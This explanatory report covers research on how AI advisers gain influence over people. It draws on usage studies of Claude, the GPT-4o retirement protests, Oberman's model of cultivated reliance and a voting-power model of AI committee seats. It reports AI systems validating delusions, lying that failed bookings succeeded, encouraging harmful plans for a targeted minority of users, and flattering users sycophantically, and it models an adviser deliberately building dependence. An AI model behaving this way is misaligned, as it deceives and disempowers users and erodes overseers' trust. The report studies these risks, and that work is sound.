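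In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, people who had talked to the AI were no more generous than anyone else when they faced a new decision about four and a half months later.

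Sceptics are mostly right that a single conversation with a persuasive AI is unlikely to change what someone believes a year later. But people make and act on many decisions long before the effect fades. Once a patient has had an operation or a manager has signed a three-year contract, it makes little difference that they would choose differently a few months later. Fading also matters less if another conversation follows the next day. None of these experiments followed people whose assistant took the same side every day for a year, which is closer to how an AI with a lasting aim would influence them.

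## What do records of everyday use show?

In an experiment, researchers choose the decision and often the side the AI takes. They don't set up ordinary conversations, so AI companies' records of these can show how often people defer to AI unprompted, and about what. But the records lack random assignment and a comparison group without AI, so they can rarely show what someone would have done otherwise.

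In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud published *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of records of everyday use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

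They illustrate this with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person might know all the facts but give in to subtle pressure to put economic needs above the environment, against their own values. Or they might understand the situation and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the AI to write a public comment. If the comment doesn't express their position, their action no longer fits their values. Each of these errors could also work against a project the person would have supported.

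The definition leaves out some things that other writers worry about. Deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment, and neither does losing a skill, unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Oberman's driver, who relied on directions, would not count as disempowered either. Disempowerment in this sense also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over whole institutions.

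It raises a problem that Lukes also faced, which is how an observer can know people's real interests. A transcript seldom reveals what someone deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. Doctors have the potential to disempower patients because they control access to medicines and shape what patients believe about their health, though good doctors don't disempower them.

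They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The table gives an example of each level above "none", with rates from Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI lets a small factual error pass (1 in 60) | The AI supports a questionable belief (1 in 245) | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
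| Distorted value judgments | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values (1 in 70) | The AI becomes the judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user hands over moral judgment systematically (1 in 2,100) |
| Distorted actions | The user wants direction on a minor decision (1 in 47) | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

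Each severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues point out that this could still be a lot of conversations. At a hypothetical 100 million a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The moderate cases may matter more for influence over decisions, since someone who regularly lets an AI make significant choices has given it a good deal of influence, even without any delusion or crisis.

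The severe rates are also the least certain. To protect privacy, Claude models did the rating. One model filtered out conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases in that row would be false alarms. The filter also caused errors in the other direction by removing roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated.

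### What people asked for

The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health and about 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

In one group of conversations, people had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. In another group, people asked whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude labelled the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. In a third, people described being followed or watched, and Claude treated coincidences as proof that they were.

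In the conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs, Claude most often agreed too strongly with what the person already thought. It rarely invented false information. People usually asked for the validation, and few pushed back. Anthropic concludes that the danger came from people "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and Claude going along with it, rather than from Claude pushing them in a particular direction.

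An AI that agrees with everyone has a different kind of influence from one that favours a particular outcome. If two sisters quarrel and each asks Claude who is right, it may tell each of them that she is. The quarrel could get worse, but Claude would not have moved the family towards an outcome it favoured. These conversations score low on common direction, one of the six dimensions that help distinguish heavy influence from takeover.

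Some of the flagged conversations may have helped people. Some partners are abusive, and a friend who says so plainly can help someone leave. The rating model had only one side of each story, so its ratings couldn't establish which partners were abusive. Sharma and colleagues also didn't compare the conversations with human advice, and friends are often quick to take sides too.

A few transcripts contained signs that the potential had been realized. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a person appeared to adopt a distorted belief, and sometimes acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In about 1 in 5,600, a person appeared to act against their own values, for instance when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have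 no reason to tell the AI.

### Rising rates and better ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping on release day, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people might have started using it or rating it.

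Better models could have raised the rate without any change in how people used them. Suppose that people rate 100 conversations in one month. Three of the conversations are potentially disempowering, and 50 of the ratings are complaints about broken code or wrong answers. If a better model prevents 40 of those complaints, only 60 ratings remain, and the three conversations make up 5% of them instead of 3%. Anthropic's records can't separate this effect from a real increase.

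People gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. Their ratings were less positive than usual when the transcript showed that they had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, often because they had come to regret it. But people who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

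If developers train models on ratings like these, they could end up rewarding replies that foster dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this process with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training to predict which ones people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting replies by the preference model's scores neither increased nor reduced the share of disempowering ones by much. Anthropic had trained this model to score replies on honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favor disempowering replies as users apparently did.

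### What a single transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations without tracking users across them, so their data can't be used to tell how many people the risk affects. Suppose everyone talks to Claude twice a day, and 1 conversation in 1,300 carries a severe risk of distorted beliefs. If these conversations are spread at random, about 43% of users will have at least one within a year. If they all belong to a few people whose every conversation carries that risk, only 1 user in 1,300 will. The second group would be much smaller and in much more danger, but the records would look the same in both cases.

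Dependence is even harder to detect. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with remarks such as "I can't get through my day without you". But someone might write that on a bad afternoon and cope well the next morning. A more dependent person might calmly ask Claude every evening how to answer their mother, and after two years be unable to write to her alone. Each of those conversations might be rated as mild or not register at all. To find such a person, researchers would have to follow them over time and see what happened when Claude wasn't available.

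Outside researchers can rarely study AI labs' usage data directly. Anthropic acknowledges that they must rely either on analyses the labs publish, where the labs often choose the questions, or on public collections of conversations that skew towards casual use. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data.

### Approving, interrupting and leaving alone

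Agent software produces a different kind of record because it logs whether users approved each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. By default, Claude Code needs the user's permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. This increase doesn't necessarily show growing deference, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the work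 and step in when something goes wrong.

That is a reasonable way to supervise a programmer, whether human or AI. It is easier with software than with most work, because you can run a program and see whether it fails. Anthropic also compared people with different levels of experience, so the most experienced group may leave out people who distrusted the agent and stopped using it long before their 750th session.

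The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly through several model releases, which suggests that users were giving the agent more freedom as well as getting a more capable one.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because the classifying model sometimes counted a human as involved when none was. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex.

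None of these figures shows who shaped the decisions. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The log records the user's choice as a human decision. But in the trial with the farming cooperative, analysts using the same product picked the option the agent leaned toward in 86% of such choices.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

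Large numbers of people have also publicly acted on behalf of a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. There was no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within a day or so OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company withdrew it again.

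*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it. One user who had named their assistant Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, about half also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent the most committed users.

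OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The protests grew larger than before. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and the daily number peaked around the retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller related model, to sort the posts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights.

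This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to rebuild their companions through the API, the service that lets other programs use OpenAI's models. OpenAI will also remove GPT-4o from the API in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

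### Whose power was it?

GPT-4o can seem to have protected itself through its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this attachment. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Training on these choices is likely to produce a model that people would miss.

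GPT-4o clearly influenced these users, who would not have campaigned for it if its replies had meant nothing to them. But Lai and Wu studied users' public posts rather than their conversations with the model, so their work gives no evidence that GPT-4o asked anyone to defend it or aimed to stay in service. Protest alone doesn't show that a product has power over people, since they also protest when a company stops making their favourite drink. Many of the campaigners had ordinary complaints, such as losing overnight a tool they had built their work around.

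The decision was always OpenAI's, and money probably explains much of what it did. Users were announcing that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, and Altman said that usage would determine how long the model stayed. Some people suspected a sales trick, a view reflected in Windows Central's headline *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. A deliberate trick seems unlikely because the company reversed itself so quickly and awkwardly, but it brought the model back only for paying users.

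OpenAI (2026) said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom didn't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. Those who did pay had to select it again for every new chat. In a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, people briefed on the decision said OpenAI also retired GPT-4o because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

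GPT-4o's users are best described as customers with some bargaining power, and their attachment to the model gave them a reason to use that power. Devotion did not control the outcome, since the second campaign was larger than the first but failed, after most customers had moved on. The users' pressure delayed the retirement by about six months. OpenAI says their feedback also directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o thus influenced both the decision about its own removal and the character of its successors, although it had no known wish to survive and the company kept the final say.

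Some campaigners now want to take away OpenAI's final say over retiring GPT-4o. In October 2026, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Anyone with suitable computers could then run a copy, and nobody, including OpenAI, could retire it.

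## How could an AI that only gives advice come to control what happens?

In August 2026, Oberman published a mathematical model of how a person's reliance on an AI might grow from one conversation to the next, which usage records can't show. In the model, the AI can only send messages, and the person is free to ignore all of them. But if the AI is rewarded for the person's approval over a long enough relationship, it earns the most reward by building up reliance until its advice determines much of what the person does.

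### How reliance grows

Suppose a driver has a usual route home and a phone that suggests a different one. On some trips the driver follows the phone, and on the others takes the usual route. The influence coefficient, ε, is the share of behaviour that currently follows the advice. When ε is 0.2, the driver follows the phone on one trip in five and makes the other four exactly as they would have without it. The chance of any outcome is therefore a weighted average:

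$$P(\text{outcome}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{own plan}) + \varepsilon\,P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{advice}).$$

If people behaved this way, the flip rate would measure ε directly. Suppose half of drivers would take the coast road without advice, and ε is 0.2. Then 60% take it when the phone recommends it and 40% when the phone recommends the motorway, a difference of 20 points. Under this assumption, the analysts in the farming cooperative trial had an ε of about 0.72 for their four choices.

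Reliance changes from one round of advice to the next. Some of it fades as people get out of the habit, and some messages add to it, for example by flattering the person. In symbols,

$$\varepsilon' = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

where ε′ is reliance in the next round, δ is the share of existing reliance that fades, and η is the share of the person's remaining independence that a message turns into reliance. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, ε goes from 0 to 0.01, then to 0.0199, and reaches about 0.63 after 100 such messages. Growth slows because there is less independence left to convert. If 1% of reliance also faded each round, ε would level off at 0.5.

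Restricting an oracle to giving answers doesn't prevent this growth, because its answers change how much its later answers can do.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, judged by the goals they started with. Suppose someone can spend each evening running, which they value at 1, or watching television, which they value at 0. On their own they would run every evening. If ε is 0.3 and the adviser always recommends television, they stay in on 30% of evenings, so the most they can guarantee is 0.7 an evening. In general, the guaranteed value is

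$$W(\varepsilon) = \max_{\text{own plans}}\ \min_{\text{messages}}\ \text{value},$$

the best result the person can secure by planning well when the adviser sends the messages that harm them most.

An adviser that always recommended running would leave this person as fit as before, but they could still guarantee only 0.7, because nothing would protect them if the recommendations changed. Like Pettit, Oberman counts power even when nobody has used it.

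The adviser's power is how much it can change what would have happened without it, which is close to Dahl's definition. In a single round, it can't change the chance of anything by more than ε. Over many rounds, even a small ε can have a large effect if a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose an adviser urges a farmer to sell the farm, and the farmer has a 5% chance of following the advice each month. The chance that the farmer sells within 50 months is 92%, even though ε never exceeds 0.05.

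Greater reliance on an adviser never reduces its power if it can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Without that condition, reliance can reduce its power. For example, an adviser that could only recommend watching television, but earned approval when the person went running, would do better with someone who ignored it. A language model can recommend almost anything, so the condition is realistic.

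Oberman also defines a disempowerment index, which compares what the person could have attained without the adviser with what they can expect now:

$$\text{loss} = \text{harm already done} + \text{guarantee lost} - \text{credit for actual help}.$$

Selling the farm counts as harm already done because the farmer now starts from a worse position, while an evening of television doesn't because the person can still run tomorrow. If the adviser always recommends running, the lost guarantee of 0.3 an evening and the credit of 0.3 cancel out, so the index is zero. A low index can therefore mean either that someone is still independent or that they rely heavily on an adviser that happens to be helping. Researchers would have to report the lost guarantee separately to tell these cases apart.

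### When it pays to cultivate reliance

Each round, the adviser either answers or cultivates. An answer is as useful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message builds reliance but is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval now. It can pay off later because, Oberman assumes, people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer more highly. The reward in each round is

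$$r = q(\text{message}) + \alpha\varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the approval a message earns by its content and αε is the bonus that comes from reliance. Cultivating lowers $q$ by an amount $c$.

In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, $c$ is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance never fades. The first cultivating message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 and raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on patience, γ, the weight of approval in the next round relative to approval now. At a patience of 0.95, approval counts for 95% as much in the next round as it does now, and about 90% as much in the round after that. If the rounds never end, the weighted gains add up to 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss only when patience is above about 0.909.

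| Patience | What the first cultivating message earns back (cost 0.1) | What the best-scoring adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | Never cultivates |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | Cultivates for 64 rounds, until ε is about 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Cultivates for 229 rounds, until ε is about 0.90 |

The adviser stops because each message has less remaining independence to convert into influence. Once ε is 0.47, another message would raise it by only about 0.005, and the later approval would no longer make up for what the adviser loses by sending it. From then on the adviser gives only useful answers, but it keeps the influence it has gained.

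The AI need not want influence for this to happen. Patience here describes how developers reward the system. Training on ratings of single replies sets it to zero, while training on whether users are still satisfied a year later would push it close to 1. The "optimal" adviser is the one whose behaviour would score highest, but real training may never produce that behaviour.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

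Suppose patience is 0.95 but ε resets to zero at the end of every session. A cultivating message can then benefit the adviser only during the rest of that session. In a 15-round session, sending one in the first round gains the adviser 0.097 over the next 14 rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 it gives up by sending the message. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102. The optimal adviser therefore cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

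The effect is small at this point. In a 16-round session, the adviser cultivates once, at the start, and ε ends at 0.01. In a 50-round session, it would cultivate 27 times and ε would reach about 0.24.

Oberman chose the numbers for illustration, not from data, and the result depends heavily on them. If 5% of reliance faded every round, the patience threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, and an adviser with a patience of 0.95 would never cultivate reliance, however long the relationship lasted. In persuasion experiments, changes of opinion mostly fade within months, though a habit of asking for advice may last longer.

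### Checking an adviser at launch

A company could test its assistant on new users, find that ε is 0.02, and correctly conclude that its advice hardly matters to them. But the relationship that develops over about 60 cultivating messages could raise the same users' ε to 0.47, and a test at launch would miss this increase.

Checking every message wouldn't solve this. No message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε, so every message would pass a test with that limit. A cultivating message can even recommend what the person had already decided to do and flatter them for that choice. An experimenter who compared the person's decisions with and without that message would find no influence, even though the message had made later messages more powerful.

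Researchers would have to remeasure the same people's flip rates as the relationship went on. Oberman proves that ε measured at launch gives no useful limit on the eventual loss without information about the adviser's patience.

A fixed limit on ε bounds how much of their guarantee a person can lose, but it leaves an incentive to cultivate below the limit. An early enough reset removes the incentive to cultivate, but it doesn't bound how much influence an adviser could gain between resets. Neither measure undoes harm already done.

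The limit also has to come from outside the relationship. Oberman points out that the people who enforce it may themselves be users.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Someone may nearly always follow an AI's recipes but hardly ever follow its medical advice. Reliance can also grow at different speeds for different topics. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or political ones with an AI, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Their reliance, measured partly by whether they acted on the AI's advice, was 7 points higher on a 100-point scale for emotional conversations than for political ones in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. A single average would hide these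 differences, so ε is better measured separately for each kind of decision.

A more serious simplification is that reliance in the model doesn't depend on how good the advice is. Oberman's driver stopped checking the directions because they were usually right, yet in the worked example a useful answer builds no reliance. If good answers do build reliance, influence will grow in 15-round sessions too, without cultivation. But people would follow an adviser less if its advice kept turning out badly, which would make it harder to use the influence against them. The model fits best where people can't tell that advice was bad, or where several options are defensible, as in the cooperative trial.

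The person in Oberman's model either obeys a message or acts as though they had never read it. Real people also use advice to form their own plans. For example, they might guess from a suggested detour that there is a traffic jam, and take a third road. Someone who used advice perfectly could guarantee at least as good an outcome as the person in the model, because they could ignore any message that didn't help.

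But reasoning about advice can also mislead people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states a view and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports, or invents, whatever best supports the view the user just stated.

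When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, this outcome was more likely than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Warning users did not eliminate it either. The simulated users had no other source of evidence, whereas most people do. Still, the simulation suggests that leaving this kind of reasoning out of the model may omit a second way for advice to change what people do. Someone with an ε of zero, who never simply obeys, could still act on beliefs produced by the AI's selection of facts.

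Oberman also assumes that people stay as capable as they were at the start. After a reset, the driver in the model goes back to finding the route alone, but a driver who has forgotten the route could not do this. If someone's skill at a task had fallen by 30%, returning ε to zero would restore only 70% of what they could once guarantee. Oberman acknowledges that neither a limit nor a reset would bound this loss of skill. The model also leaves out changes in what people want, which Lukes considered the supreme form of power.

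Another reason a reset may be weaker in practice than in the model is that deleting a chat history erases only what the AI has stored, while the model's reset returns the person's reliance to zero. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some of their AI models access to each person's earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, but it had little effect on most outcomes. Sadness at parting from the AI rose over the month whether or not it could remember them, so some of the habit evidently stays with the person.

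Finally, the adviser has a reason to cultivate reliance only if approval rises with it. Kirk and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, although attachment had grown. Relative to political conversations, helpfulness ratings fell in emotional conversations while reliance rose, which is the opposite of what Oberman assumes.

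Individuals differed, however. About 45% of participants came to like the AI more as they became more attached to it, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The friendlier versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. A system trained on ratings might therefore gain little from users' attachment, while one trained on whether they come back could gain a lot. *Position* (2026), a position paper on users' well-being, argues that retention goals and usage-based pricing already favour replies that keep people engaged.

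### Training on what users like

In Oberman's example, cultivation lowers approval at first. But if people enjoy flattery as soon as they read it, even an adviser that seeks only immediate approval will flatter them. Most experiments on training with feedback have tested this simpler danger.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to provide it, although its safety training had taught it not to.

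When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to give it to those users and behave properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy hardly changed. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model began discouraging people from booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

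The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would. It shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users who do. An average ε across all users would hide this.

Training models to win an audience's approval can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

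Meta has tested this kind of training on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The most heavily trained version earned 28% more hearts than the ordinary one, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before and started saying goodbye too soon. Users often send a heart as they leave, so the model learned to use phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

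An adviser that hurries people out of the conversation does little to make them rely on it. The result fits Oberman's view that an adviser rewarded only for immediate results has no reason to build a relationship with the people it advises. But Han and colleagues propose training on longer-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust, which could give it one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the company released it because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's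 training rewards, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy, so the ratings alone may not have caused the problem.

People's preference for agreement can be quite weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. In the collection with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 36% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25%. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, agreement also had a 23-point advantage when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. It had a slight disadvantage in a collection that recruited people from five countries to express diverse values.

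Even a weak preference can have a large effect once training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that mild training makes a model more sycophantic when replies that endorse a false belief earn more reward on average than replies that correct it. Suppose replies differ only in whether they agree, and raters prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under a common way of turning preferences into rewards,

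$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{\beta},$$

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the model endorsed a false belief in 20% of its replies before training, it would do so in about 41% when β is 5 and 65% when β is 10. The effect almost disappears if the model already corrects nearly everyone, because training then has few agreeing replies to reinforce.

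Information about a user can make an assistant more likely to agree with them, even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant could therefore become more agreeable as it learned about a person, even if nobody had rewarded it for making them reliant.

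These experiments provide good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery and deception that win approval immediately. They provide much less evidence for Oberman's more distinctive prediction that an adviser would give up approval now to gain influence later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm compared with one or two, but the training was too unstable for this result to be conclusive. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The model exploited some of the same weaknesses in its reward as it had when trained on single replies, for example by asking several questions at once. Four replies are too few for the adviser in Oberman's example to benefit from giving up approval.

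AI advisers may come to be trained on longer-term outcomes. After withdrawing its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. In Oberman's model, however, it would also make the adviser give more weight to future rewards, which increases what it gains by making people reliant. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes that developers also track users' loss of skill and use those measurements in training, which could penalise a form of dependence that satisfied users might never report.

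## How can AI's share of a collective decision be measured?

Oberman's model has one adviser and one person, but committees, boards and parliaments make many of the most important decisions. An AI can influence a group by advising its members, becoming a member itself, or choosing what the group votes on. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to track all three kinds of influence. Their model, published in April 2026 by the American policy research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn many preferences into one decision.

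### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. In the standard definition, given in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021), a set of voters is decisive for option $x$ over option $y$ if the whole group ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other voters want. The set is decisive outright if this holds for every pair of options. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

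Suppose a committee has five members and needs three votes to pass anything. Any group of three or more members is decisive, but only the groups of three are minimal. There are ten such groups, and each member belongs to six.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are human. If two AI systems take over two of the five seats and vote independently, the minimal coalitions still have three members, but only one of the ten is entirely human. Six include one AI and three include both. The three humans can still pass anything they all support, but if one of them dissents, the other two need an AI's vote.

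### Two copies of one AI

If the two AI seats belong to copies of one model that always vote together, their share of seats understates their power. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is a voter's share of all "swings", which are cases where a voter could change the result by switching sides.

The two copies act as a single voter with two votes. The three humans can vote in eight different ways. If none of them votes yes, the pair can't pass the motion, and if all three do, the pair can't stop it. In the other six cases the pair decides. Each human also faces eight combinations of other people's votes, but decides the result in only two: when the pair votes yes and both other humans vote no, and when the pair votes no and both other humans vote yes. That makes 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 swings, so

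$$\text{AI pair} = \frac{6}{12} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{each human} = \frac{2}{12} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The AI has 40% of the seats and 50% of the power.

| Committee | AI's share of seats | AI's share of power | Cases in which a given human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Three humans, two independent AIs | 40% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Three humans, two copies voting together | 40% | 50% | 25% |
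| Two humans, three copies voting together | 60% | 100% | 0% |

Between the second row and the third, nobody loses a seat, but each human decides the result less often. Between the third and the fourth, one more seat takes the AI from half the power to all of it, because its three copies can now pass or block anything by themselves. Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of arrangement the end state of their model, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

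The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* tests that assumption against American and European elections and rejects it. The assumption also matters in small committees. If each human independently votes yes on 90% of motions, all three do so 73% of the time, and the AI pair decides 27% of motions instead of 75%. The Shapley-Shubik index, which *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* compares with Banzhaf's, measures how often each voter completes a majority when voters join a coalition one at a time. It also gives the AI pair one half here, though the two indices can disagree. Both describe what the rules allow and are most useful before a committee has a voting record.

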